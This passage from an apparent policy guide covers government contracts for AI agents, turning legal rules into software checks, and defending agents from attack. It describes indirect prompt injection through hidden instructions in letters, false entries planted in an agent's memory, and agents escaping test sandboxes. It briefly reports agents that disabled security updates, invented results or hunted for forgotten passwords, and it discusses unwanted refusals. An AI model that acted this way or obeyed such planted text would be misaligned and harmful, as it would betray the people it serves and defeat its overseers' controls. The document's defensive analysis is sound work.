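Anthropic argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. American agencies can buy some kinds of location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst with a spreadsheet could do little with a billion such records, but an AI agent could use them to profile everyone in a city. A contract that allows "any lawful use" would permit this wherever no law prohibits it. The phrase is also a weak limit on weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after senior review and the department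 can rewrite the directive.

Both sides could test the reliability claim, and it should lapse when a model passes. The surveillance gap is a matter for Congress, because a limit in one company's contract protects nobody if the agency can buy a similar model from another supplier, and a company can drop its limit without asking the public. Anthropic's position therefore makes most sense as a stopgap.

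The department's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it do, but a weaker one for the designation. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as either too dangerous to use or too essential to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but the unpredictability that troubled the majority is common to all these models, including those the department bought instead.

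### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's published account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the contract rules out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI kept the models on cloud servers and runs the safeguards itself. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

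Google reportedly signed a contract in April that states its models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. On 1 May the department announced a wider group of suppliers for its classified networks. The group included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), but not Anthropic.

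These deals are worded more like Anthropic's than one would expect from the dispute. The main difference is who decides doubtful cases. Where a limit applies only if law or policy already requires it, the department's lawyers decide what it means, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the policy changed. OpenAI has more technical control because it runs safeguards on servers that its models need, whereas Anthropic could rely only on a promise once Claude Gov was installed. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" has still trained its model to refuse some things, so a headquarters has to test for unwanted refusals whatever the contract terms.

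### NSPM-11 on suppliers' power

Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Companies must also be unable to disable or degrade the system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

A right to suspend a cloud account gives the supplier such a capability, as does a filter that the supplier runs and can tighten at short notice, but a promise not to use a model for some purpose does not do so by itself. Read literally, the rule is therefore stricter for a hosted service such as OpenAI's than for a copy installed on a government network.

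The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies may terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform and can leave it owing money. They may also terminate for convenience, which requires no fault and normally means the agency pays for work already done. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

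Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the termination rule as targeting companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The rule never mentions usage policies, so a supplier can't tell in advance whether insisting on one counts as the pattern of conduct it forbids. A supplier that fears termination may also avoid disclosing its model's weaknesses. The order to bring in models from several suppliers carries less of this risk, because a department with a tested alternative has less reason to coerce a supplier.

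### Buying AI for civilian agencies

American civilian agencies buy AI under M-25-22, the companion to M-25-21, OMB's memorandum on using AI. M-25-22 applies to most new AI contracts since autumn 2025 and excludes national security systems. Contracts must bar suppliers from training publicly available models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. They must also protect the agency from depending on one supplier, for example through portable data and clear pricing. For high-impact uses, they must let the agency do the testing and monitoring that M-25-21 requires.

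A second OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements a presidential order that the government buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It also requires agencies to ask suppliers for a description of the model, a way for users to report bad outputs, and the acceptable use policy, so an agency sees the usage rules before it signs a contract.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole government, proposed extending the Pentagon's approach to civilian purchasing. Its draft clause would give agencies a licence for "any lawful government purpose" and forbid an AI system to refuse work because of its supplier's own policies. Industry groups objected, and an agency should check the clause's current status before drafting a contract. Such a ban is hard to comply with because it is often unclear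 whether a model's trained refusal reflects law, safety or company policy.

### The clauses a contract must settle

**Permitted uses.** A broad "any lawful use" term suits a platform such as GenAI.mil, because nobody could list in advance everything its well over a million users will do. For a single agent, a short list of permitted uses is usually better. The parties will have to renegotiate whenever the agent's task grows, but the deploying body should be reviewing the agent then anyway. If the supplier insists on prohibitions, both sides should define them by facts that an outsider could check. For example, "no connection to any system that assigns weapons to targets" is easier to apply than "no autonomous warfare". The contract should also provide that the commander's interpretation applies during an operation and that the parties argue about it afterwards, which removes the need for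 the phone call that Michael objected to.

A contract that fixes the model version keeps earlier test results valid, but the agent misses improvements and security fixes. Automatic updates provide these but can invalidate the test results. A workable compromise is a notice period with both versions available, long enough for the deploying body to repeat its tests. The notice clause has to cover filters and any standing instructions that the supplier adds, because a change to either can alter the agent's behaviour while the model's name stays the same.

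A supplier that holds the model's logs can spot misuse and diagnose faults, but it also holds sensitive data such as claimants' income records or a military force's fuel plans. If the government holds the logs, the supplier can't tell whether users have followed its usage policy. An inspector with the right clearance could read the logs and tell the supplier only whether a breach occurred. That would have given Anthropic more assurance than risk scores it couldn't see.

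Standard commercial terms often forbid customers to probe a model's safeguards, so a public body needs written permission to do so and to bring in outside testers. Suppliers reasonably fear that a list of weaknesses will leak. The contract can address this by limiting who sees the results, without limiting what testers may attempt, which would make the results less useful. For Claude Gov, the department and the cloud companies tested each new model before approving it, and Anthropic's role was to answer their questions.

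**Incident reporting.** The contract should require the supplier and the agency to report incidents to each other, because the supplier may learn of a fault from another customer. A short deadline produces incomplete first reports, but a long one lets other agencies keep using a model with the same fault. The definition of an incident should include unexpected refusals as well as harmful actions. According to Crowell & Moring, a US executive order of 20 November 2026 requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work, and to withhold communications that officials judge to be privileged. Suppliers and agencies need to agree in advance how they will answer a congressional committee that asks about an agent's failure.

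**Exit.** The supplier will want a right to suspend service if a customer breaks the rules, but suspending an agent that is in use can hurt people who did nothing wrong. The contract can require notice and a transition period, and limit immediate suspension to narrow emergencies such as a stolen account. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which gives some idea of how long a large organisation needs. A copy of the model on the government's own servers protects it best, but the supplier must then trust the government to keep a very valuable file secure. A cheaper safeguard is for the deploying body to own its instructions, rules and test cases, and to keep a second model tested. An American defence body also has to know which models its contractors use in their agents. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a defence contract clause that obliges contractors to reduce supply chain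 risk, and a supply chain risk designation can affect a subcontractor unknown to headquarters.

The two agents' contracts might settle these points as follows.

| Clause | Benefits agent | Supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Gathering evidence, drafting and letters for named benefits | Stocks, units and proposed reallocations; no target selection |
| Model changes | 60 days' notice, with the old version available throughout | No change on the classified network until the headquarters approves it |
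| Logs | Held by the ministry until the time for appeals has passed | Held on the classified network; a cleared inspector checks the target rule |
| Testing access | Ministry and outside auditors | Cleared government testers |
| Incident reporting | 24 hours both ways, with a fuller report later | Immediately to the duty officer; the supplier gets a version without secrets |
| Exit | Six months' service after notice, and all data returned | Installed copy usable for a year after the contract ends, with a tested second model |

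The headquarters using the supply agent has no reason to press the supplier to drop its rule on targets while the agent only moves fuel. The rule also gives the headquarters a second safeguard if an officer asks the agent about targets. If the commander later wants to use the agent for targeting, the staff should first ask the supplier what its tests showed, then run their own.

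## Turning written policy into rules that software enforces

The statutes, orders, contracts and delegation policies that bind the two agents are written for people. A model can read them too and will follow them most of the time, but a mission-critical constraint needs more reliability than that. The deploying body therefore has to decide which rules software should enforce and rewrite them in a form software can apply.

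### Three places to put a rule

The easiest place to put a rule is in the model itself, through its instructions or training. This can cover any kind of rule, including rules about tone and tact, but it doesn't guarantee compliance, because everything else the model reads also affects its output. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave agents for an airline, a car and a medical records system their complete written policies. In between 20% and 78% of tasks, the agents still broke rules that ordinary code could have enforced.

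Exceptions to exceptions, which are common in statutes, cause particular trouble. For example, a claimant may be excused from an interview if she is ill, but still have to attend if a doctor has declared her fit to travel. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on such rules in *Confidently Wrong*. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft statute. Ten further attempts at each of the seven questions it missed produced no correct answers. A prompt that warned the model about the problem cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

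By April most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. Accuracy had improved, but a ministry that approved the model on the March results would have been using a model that no longer behaved as it had in testing. The researchers' company sells the alternative, an engine that executes coded rules. The engine got all 225 scenarios in the study right, but it was executing the same specification that defined the right answers.

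A second model can review the agent's actions before they take effect. It can apply standards that code cannot express, but it also makes mistakes. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model applied a plain-language policy to stop programmers' prompts from leaking sensitive data. It scored 96.5% on the study's blocking measure, with 3.0% false alarms over 927 prompts. The score was as low as 86.4% when a different model applied the same policy. *PROBE* (2026) compared a reviewing model with two human annotators on 207 cases that needed judgement. The model reported violations in 77% of cases and the humans in 20%. About three-quarters of the model's alarms were false, which soon leads staff to stop reading them.

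A policy check outside the model is deterministic: the same inputs always produce the same answer, and no persuasive wording in an email can change that answer. Such a check guarantees that a forbidden action never takes effect, provided that every relevant action passes through the check and the facts it receives are true (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). The guarantee covers only the rules that somebody has written. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a set of fixed rules caught every fault of four types in 400 agent runs, but none of the faults of two other types. A rule added afterwards caught all 50 faults of one missing type, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the test's own checker had passed.

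Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the 126 requirements in their three policies. Of those enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation and common sense. Agents completed at least as many tasks with these checks as without them, probably because a blocked agent learns the reason and tries something else. The enforceable share would probably be lower for a welfare statute, which relies more on words such as "reasonable". The medical policy was also drafted by a model for the study.

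A mission-critical constraint should therefore go into the policy check whenever code can express it. Repeating it in the instructions saves the agent from proposing actions that the check will block. The reviewing model is most useful for constraints that code cannot express, as long as a human decides how to respond to its alarms.

### From a written rule to an enforced one

The benefits agent must send a claimant the evidence and allow time to reply before any decision against them. Suppose the statute gives 21 days. The ministry can turn this requirement into a rule that software enforces in six steps.

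1. **Find the action.** The statute speaks of a decision, but the agent has no tool for taking one. It can save a draft decision, so the check applies there. Checking only the official's final decision would be too late, because the official would already be working from a finished refusal.

2. **List the facts.** The check needs to know whether the draft goes against the claimant, when the ministry sent the evidence, and whether the claimant has replied.

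3. **Find a source for each fact.** The agent could supply all three, but then the check would test only the agent's own account. A model that labels a cut as an "adjustment" would pass. The check should instead compare the amount in the draft with the payment system, take the posting date from the mail log and look for a reply in the register of incoming post.

4. **Set the outcome.** The check blocks the draft until the 21 days are over. If a reply is on file by then, it allows the draft. If there is none, it refers the file to an official, because the ministry's lawyers have ruled that silence is not an admission.

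5. **Set the priority.** Two rules can give different outcomes for the same action, and the check has to know which one wins.

6. **Write test cases.** These should fall just either side of every line: a draft on day 20 and on day 22, a payment cut by one penny, an evidence letter that came back undelivered, a day when the mail log is offline.

The third step matters because an agent often can't see the fact that makes its action a breach. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 risky cases of this kind, and each model broke the policy in at least 54 of them. Adding the policy to the prompt helped inconsistently. Code that checked actions against a record of the actual facts was better suited to the job, but the test gave it a complete record, which few ministries have.

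The fourth step often exposes questions that the written rule leaves open. If a claimant replies on day five, the lawyers must decide whether the agent may start drafting or must wait in case she sends more. Here they decide that it must wait. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that legally trained people who coded Australia's Copyright Act produced different rules unless they first agreed on key terms. Lawyers therefore have to approve the coded rule as well as the original text.

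Somebody other than the programmer should supply the expected answers for the test cases. Otherwise, a programmer who has misread the statute will write tests that confirm the misreading. Bae avoided this by comparing coded rules with 10,901 annual statements in which Korean companies disclosed whether they counted as small or medium-sized. On one disputed provision, the disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where it mattered and contradicted it in the other 59. A ministry could use past appeal decisions in the same way.

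The delegation policy is another source of tests. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. These correspond to allow, refer and block. Testers then try to push the agent across each boundary, and repeat the attempts after every model upgrade. So far, the researchers have applied this only on paper, to a hospital discharge agent.

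Models can do part of the translation. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) used one to turn written access rules into Rego, a common language for policy checks. Of the rules the tool accepted, 95.3% produced code that compiled. The code passed 98.9% of negative tests but only 82.2% of positive ones. Positive tests usually check requests that the rule should allow. If they did here, the errors mostly blocked legitimate requests.

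In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) added two checks to this process. One model drafts rules in Cedar, another policy language. A program rejects drafts that contain errors or contradictions, and a second model compares the rules' meaning with the original text. Mondl and colleagues applied this method to the 88-rule medical policy that Hong and colleagues had used, then replayed recorded runs through the resulting rules. The new rules blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs in which an agent that already had Hong's checks tried to change a record.

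The paper presents this as wide coverage, yet none of those tasks encouraged the agent to break a rule. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing anything. After being blocked, a live agent might have done both and continued, but a replay can't show that. The result shows that the translated rules are strict, but someone would still have to compare each one with the policy to find out whether it is correct.

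### Policy Cards

A deploying body needs to store its coded rules in a form that auditors, lawyers and software can all read. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for this. Each rule on a card names an actor, an action, a resource and a condition, and has one of three effects: allow, deny or refer to a human. An exception must name the person who approved it, give the reason and expire. One example exception, for remote clinics, lasts 12 hours and needs two people's approval. The card also lists duties, the records to keep, and events that count as automatic failure.

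A validator program checks a card's form, rejecting any card that lacks a required section, expires before it starts, or sets a log retention period shorter than the interval between reviews. Mavračić prints three rules from a card for a bank's payments agent. A £500 payment to a new payee matches none of them, and a £100 payment to a known payee from an unexpected location matches both the rule that allows it and the rule that refers it. The full card may settle both cases, but none of the validator's published checks would find such gaps and overlaps.

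Mavračić also wrote a card for an assistant that helps plan drone missions for a coalition. It forbids the agent to use force by itself and refers every target designation to a human. The agent's plans must keep drones clear of friendly forces, and the system must log every human override in a record that nobody can alter. Mavračić concludes that the format can hold several countries' rules of engagement. The example shows that such rules can be written in the format, but not that software can enforce them. Enforcing the rule about friendly forces, for instance, requires the current position of every friendly unit.

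Mavračić reports no results from running an agent under any of the cards, so it is unknown how often agents would keep to them. Mavračić describes software gateways that enforce a card, but also agents that read their own card and judge their own actions. In the second case, the card is only a well-organised instruction. The headquarters could use the format for the supply agent, provided that a check outside the model applies it.

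### AgenticRei

Most policy languages can express that an action is allowed or forbidden, but public law also imposes duties and grants exemptions from them. Joshi and colleagues' system, AgenticRei, represents all of these using deontic logic, the logic of what someone may, must or must not do. Software reduces each proposed action to an actor, an operation and a target. The system then permits the action, prohibits it, or denies it by default if no rule applies. It also denies the action if an internal error occurs.

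One of the researchers' examples concerns an agent that makes payments:

- **Prohibition:** the agent may not make a high-value payment by itself.
- **Permission:** it may do so with an approval credential from the treasury authority that the policy names.
- **Obligation:** after such a payment, it must file a report with the US financial crime authority within 15 days.
- **Exemption:** it need not file if the law exempts the other party. Joshi and colleagues call this a dispensation.

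A separate rule gives the permission priority over the prohibition. This priority rule has its own owner and history, and it doesn't depend on the order in which a programmer listed the other rules. Rules can also apply to categories. A ban on reading health information covers every type of record that someone has declared to be health information, including types added later. This would help a ministry that keeps sick notes, disability assessments and hospital letters in different systems, as long as someone classifies each new type correctly.

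Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions. AgenticRei can register a duty, set a deadline and raise an alarm when the deadline passes, but it can't make the agent act. If a duty must come before another action, the deploying body can block that action until the duty is done, as with the benefits agent's rule on evidence. This doesn't work for a report due 15 days after a payment, because the payment has already been made. A mission-critical duty of that kind therefore needs a named person to receive the alarm.

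Joshi and colleagues measured only speed. Each decision took less than ten milliseconds on a single machine, so such a check need not slow an agent noticeably. Their prototype simulates credential verification by matching the issuer's name, without checking a digital signature. They also concede that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and a welfare ministry may employ nobody with both.

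### The benefits agent's rule table

The ministry's four constraints fit into a short table. A lower number means a higher priority.

| Constraint | Action checked | Facts and their source | Outcome | Priority | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical records held for another purpose | Reading any record | Record type and purpose, from the data register | Block, and refer if the task needs the record | 1 | A sick note filed under a different benefit |
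| Only an official may refuse, reduce or stop a payment | Any change to a payment | User's identity and authority, from the staff directory | Block the agent in every case | 1 | A draft that changes a payment when the agent saves it |
| Evidence and time to reply before an adverse decision | Saving an adverse draft | Amounts from the payment system, dates from the mail log and post register | Block for 21 days, then allow if there is a reply and refer if not | 2 | An evidence letter that came back undelivered |
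| Requests for evidence must be proportionate | Sending a letter that asks for documents | Documents already held, from the claim file | Block if the ministry has the document, otherwise refer | 3 | Two years of bank statements to settle a £5 discrepancy |

The agent has no tool for changing payments, but the second row covers side effects like those of the Canadian ticketing system.

Two of these rules can conflict. Suppose an official lawfully consults a claimant's disability record and relies on one page of it to propose a reduction. The ministry must send the claimant that page with the rest of the evidence, but the agent that prepares the evidence letters may not read the record.

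Many policy checks, including Palumbo and colleagues' system, resolve conflicts between rules by letting any prohibition override the others. Here that would protect the record but leave the claimant without the evidence. The rule on adverse drafts would then block the decision too, and nobody would work on the file. Blocking an action satisfies a prohibition but can itself breach a duty. Because the prohibition applies only to the agent and the duty applies to the whole ministry, the ministry pairs the block with a referral to an official, who adds the page and sends the letter.

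Software can't check whether a request meets the standard of proportionality, but it can enforce some narrower rules, such as blocking a request for a document the ministry already holds. Hong and colleagues describe this general technique of replacing a vague rule with a narrower one. They suggest that an airline that doesn't want its agent to volunteer compensation could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". The tool would then stay blocked for a customer who asks for "my money back". A cap of three documents per letter could also give the wrong result, since one request for a diary can be more intrusive than ten requests for payslips.

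Bae's comparison cases show that outcomes under such standards can change over time. German hospitals need a minimum number of certain operations to be entitled to perform them, but insurers may accept hospitals below the threshold unless they have "justified substantial doubts". The share of these hospitals that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64% over the decisions that Bae studied. A program written to match the early decisions would have got many of the later ones wrong. For the benefits agent, the check enforces only that an official has approved each request and recorded why it was proportionate, and can't assess whether the official judged well.

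### How enforcement fails

A check that applies a rule correctly to a wrong fact still produces a wrong result. If the mail log says that the evidence letter went out but the claimant moved house in May, the 21 days run even though the letter went to the old address. The ministry can take facts from the system closest to the event, record the age of each one, and refer the file when a fact is missing or two sources disagree. These steps don't catch errors that every source shares. Robodebt's averaged incomes came from genuine tax records, so a policy check would have accepted them. The only protection against such errors is for claimants to be able to see the facts and dispute them.

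Some breaches, like the leak of a secret stock report by email, can be detected only by checking several permitted steps together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that redacts one file, merges it with a second, copies the result and emails it to an outside company. If the second file was confidential, the email leaks confidential information despite the redaction. Cedar, the language that Mondl and colleagues used, can't catch this by itself because it doesn't keep a record of earlier steps.

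Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records which documents and messages fed into each action. A rule can then block an outgoing email if its chain of inputs includes both a sensitive file and a document from an untrusted source. They tested it on an agent that ran on a small, older model and had access to classified files and an email tool. With only a written instruction against leaks, the agent sent top-secret data to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent none and still completed the legitimate task every time.

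In a larger test, the protection caused a bigger drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter rule, which blocks any important action once the agent has read untrusted text, reduced it to 33.2%. Arora and colleagues suggest the cruder measure of banning dangerous combinations of tools.

Tracking sources works only if the sources carry the right labels. Since the headquarters treats the supply agent's combined tables as secret, it can add a rule that automatically labels as secret anything drawn from more than one brigade's report. An agent that sent out one brigade's figures a day, in separate runs, would still get past a check that keeps no record of earlier runs. FORGE also did not check the agent's final written answer in the larger test, and its remaining failures happened there.

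**Unforeseen actions.** Nobody can list everything an agent might try, so the check should deny any action that no rule allows. This approach depends on each tool having a narrow purpose. If one tool can send any request to any website, thousands of different actions reach the check under a single name. When Hong and colleagues replaced general-purpose web tools with eight specific ones in their medical tests, rule-breaking fell from 39% to 23% of ordinary tasks before they added any checks.

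Denial by default also blocks useful actions that nobody anticipated, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers who lose patience with strict rules switch the protection off. Referring unknown actions to a human allows useful ones to go ahead, but someone must be on duty to review them. The check can't detect an action that reaches the outside world by a route that bypasses it.

Changes to a law are often set out outside its main text. In Bae's Korean study, an addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. Adding this and a related rule to the program raised its agreement with the companies' own statements from 83–86% to 89–90%. A ministry that coded only the current text of its statute would make the same kind of error for every claim that began before an amendment.

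Each coded rule therefore needs a start date, an end date, a link to its source and an owner who watches for changes. AgenticRei also stores a digital fingerprint of the rule set with every decision, so an appeal tribunal can find out which version applied. For rules of engagement, the check can stop all affected actions unless it has the latest order. These measures don't help when a court rules that officials have been misreading a law, as the highest Dutch administrative court did in the childcare benefits affair. A policy check would have enforced the unlawful reading in every case until that ruling.

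The simplest arrangement for a coalition headquarters gives each country its own policy check, and a proposal goes ahead only if every check allows it. This works for prohibitions but fails when one country's orders require something that another's forbid. Suppose the supply agent receives an ally's report of a threat to a road. Another ally's orders require an immediate warning to every convoy, but the ally that supplied the report forbids its release to the convoys' civilian drivers. The agent would breach one of these rules whether or not it sent the warning.

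Neither system solves this problem yet. Mavračić leaves the layering of several jurisdictions' rules to future work, despite the coalition card. Joshi and colleagues have no protocol for letting a junior authority add to a senior one's rules without overriding them, and sovereign allies have no senior authority. Rules of engagement are also often secret from partners, who could learn something about them from what a country's check refuses. The allies can agree on some cases before the operation, for example that a warning may go out without its source. For the rest, the agent has to refer the matter to an officer from each country, and the convoy has to wait for their decision.

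## Limiting an agent's access and defending it from attack

An attacker who wants an agent to break its rules will try to get around the policy check or feed it false facts, which may be easier to do through the agent than by breaking into the network. The deploying body should assume that some attacks on the model will succeed, and limit the agent's access so that those attacks can do little damage.

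### The six agencies' five groups of risk

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

Privilege is what an agent's accounts allow it to do. The organisation with the procurement agent reviewed these permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Other agents came to rely on its results and trust all its actions. This let the attacker use carefully worded requests to make the agent do things an ordinary user had no right to do, without breaking into the finance system.

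An agent can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone uses to do what they are not allowed to do themselves. This can happen without an attacker. If a clerk who is allowed to see only one brigade's stocks asks a supply agent which brigade is lowest on fuel, the agent may answer from records the clerk is not allowed to read.

Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation puts the system together. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which nobody has reviewed properly, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps using old approvals to reach sensitive account functions. The agent is poorly isolated from neighbouring agents, so the attacker also reaches billing and refunds.

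Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in a harmful way, such as the one that disabled security updates to keep a system running, and agents that someone persuades to do harm. In one scenario, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider has no authority over the logs. The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, but the agent did what the insider asked, and the organisation's mistake was to let an update tool write to almost any file. Narrower permissions would have helped here as much as with the procurement agent.

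Structural risks come from the connections between agents. A small fault in the coordinating software can make agents hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. If one agent then picks a malicious tool, the tool's output can carry harmful instructions to the rest.

The last group, accountability, concerns what investigators can find out after a fault. An agent may act differently when given the same prompt, so rerunning it may not reproduce the fault. Its tools may also act outside the part of the system that staff monitor.

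### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the model should obey. An attacker can therefore try to give an agent orders without contacting it directly, by hiding them in a letter, web page or document that the agent will read later. This is called indirect prompt injection.

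The benefits agent reads letters from anyone who makes a claim. A fraudster could add a line in white type, invisible to an official, telling the agent to treat the evidence as complete, and could send the same line with hundreds of claims. The ministry can't simply block text that looks like an instruction, because honest claimants often write things like "Please ignore my last letter."

An agent in a headquarters may read intercepted messages from an enemy who expected them to be intercepted and given to an agent. A false claim in such a message may be enough to mislead the agent, even without an instruction. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants a false entry in an agent's memory, such as a note that a certain alert is always harmless. The agent then dismisses real alerts long after the attacker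 has gone, even though its model and tools work as before.

Suppliers train models to resist injected instructions, and filters can catch some of them. The six agencies say only that strong controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. In a January 2025 test by NIST, the American standards agency, the strongest existing attack took over an agent in 11% of attempts, while the strongest new attack, which the testers developed against that agent, succeeded in 81%. The model is now two years old, so neither number is a current failure rate. But the difference suggests that a test using only published attacks can greatly understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

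A more dependable protection is to separate reading from acting, as Abuadbba and colleagues recommend for tools. The deploying body can extend this to whole agents. One agent reads the letters but has no tool that changes anything, and it passes on only dates, amounts and other facts in a fixed form. A hidden instruction can still mislead this agent, but the agent can't pass the instruction on because its output contains no free text. The fixed form also leaves out relevant details, such as a claimant's explanation that she was in hospital, so a ministry official has to read the letter as well.

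### The defences and what they cost

Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* reports that many people instead give an agent their personal login, so nobody can tell from the log whether the official or the agent took an action. NIST recommends tying the agent's identity to the person or system that operates it. This also helps against the confused deputy, because software can check both sets of permissions and release only what both the agent and the person asking may see. The six agencies also tell organisations to keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Keeping the registry accurate would be a large job for the Pentagon, where any member of staff can build an agent.

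Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A calendar assistant, for example, needs access only to its user's meetings. NIST warns that an agent looking for another route to its goal may find and use a forgotten password, so an organisation also has to remove old credentials across its systems.

Applying least privilege mainly takes staff time, because someone has to work out which records and functions each tool needs. Older systems may offer only broad roles. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an identity standards body, told NIST that the infrastructure expected to provide such detailed control is still maturing. Tight permissions also produce more requests for approval, and people who receive too many start to click "allow" without reading. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to reduce these requests.

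A credential is the key or token that an agent presents to prove it may use a service. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Developers often leave them in configuration files and logs, where a thief can find them and use them for months. The six agencies want credentials to expire when the job is done, and those for powerful actions to be issued only when needed. Newer protocols also bind a token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. The service that issues the credentials then becomes critical, because every agent stops if it fails, and an attacker who controls it can issue credentials at will.

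The customer support agent went wrong because the system checked permissions only once. The agencies recommend checking the agent's identity and authority at every request, through a central service. Sending each check over a network adds some delay. As with issuing credentials, the larger drawback is relying on a service that must always be running.

Segmentation divides a network into zones so that an attacker who takes over one agent can't reach the others. Staff have to verify the barriers, since agents have escaped from test environments that were supposed to be closed. Each zone may need its own servers and perhaps its own copy of the model, which is expensive. People also have to move information between zones, which uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

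Attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble real ones, and agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An organisation can restrict its agents to tools and versions it has examined, and forbid tools from loading new code while they run. Reviewing each new version delays security fixes as well as new features. If a supplier fixes a security flaw and the review takes three weeks, the agent runs with a publicly known flaw for those three weeks, so security fixes need a faster review.

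Logs are useful only if the agent can't alter them. The six agencies would deny agents write access to logs and require human approval before a record is deleted. The harness can write the logs instead. A complete log is long and repetitive. It also copies whatever the agent read, including income records or secret stock figures, so it needs as much protection as the originals. The log should also name the person who made each request and the documents the agent had just read, because the procurement agent's log lacked these details and looked normal.

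A deploying body that can't put every control in place at once should start with least privilege and segmentation. These limit the damage even when an attacker fully controls the model, whereas a filter gives no protection against an attack that gets past it. The six agencies advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards mature.

### What government networks add

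An agent can't run on a government network without an authority to operate, which is a named official's formal acceptance of the security risk. In the United States, the official receives a description of the system, an independent assessment of its security controls and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The process often takes months. Because the official is judging security, an agent that drafts unlawful refusals can still be approved if the system is secure.

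The process is also an imperfect fit for agents. Significant changes to a system are supposed to reopen the decision, and engineers easily recognise a new server as a significant change. They may overlook a new tool description because it is only a few lines of text, even though it can change what the agent does far more.

Cloud services need an additional approval. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises them, reviews a service so that each agency doesn't have to repeat all the work. It has low, moderate and high levels, according to the harm a breach could do. The Pentagon adds its own levels, including one for secret information. A FedRAMP authorisation covers the supplier's service but not the data and tools an agency connects to it, which determine most of what an attacker could do through an agent. The agency therefore still needs its own authority to operate.

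American forces keep unclassified, secret and top secret information on separate networks. Moving information up to a more secret network is fairly easy, but moving it down requires a controlled gateway, and often a person, to check each item. An agent needs a separate copy on each network it uses, with its own model, updates and authorisation. Once a copy has read anything secret, staff have to treat its memory as secret, so they can't move that copy to a lower network.

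Separate networks don't prevent harmless facts from becoming secret in combination. Boese, Peretti and colleagues (2026) look forward to agents that integrate the Pentagon's information "across classifications and commands" in *Agentic AI White Paper*, a document by federal staff, suppliers and academics. Such agents would be useful, but they would also continually create new secrets by combining facts. Limiting how many units an agent may query in one run reduces the danger but defeats the purpose of an agent meant to compare units. It is more practical to let the agent combine facts freely on the secret network and have the gateway control what leaves. If the gateway keeps a running record of what each outside recipient has received, it can also catch an agent that releases one brigade's figures a day, which could add up to a secret.

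A ship or forward headquarters may also lose its satellite link for days, and the agent then can't renew its credentials or reach the central permission service. If it stops, staff lose it when they may need it most. If it continues on stored permissions, it has the same weakness as the customer support agent, and an order withdrawing its access won't reach it. A reasonable compromise is a local permission service with a signed copy of the rules that expires after a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. After that, the agent may only read data, so staff need enough practice to do its other work by hand.

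### NIST's work on agents

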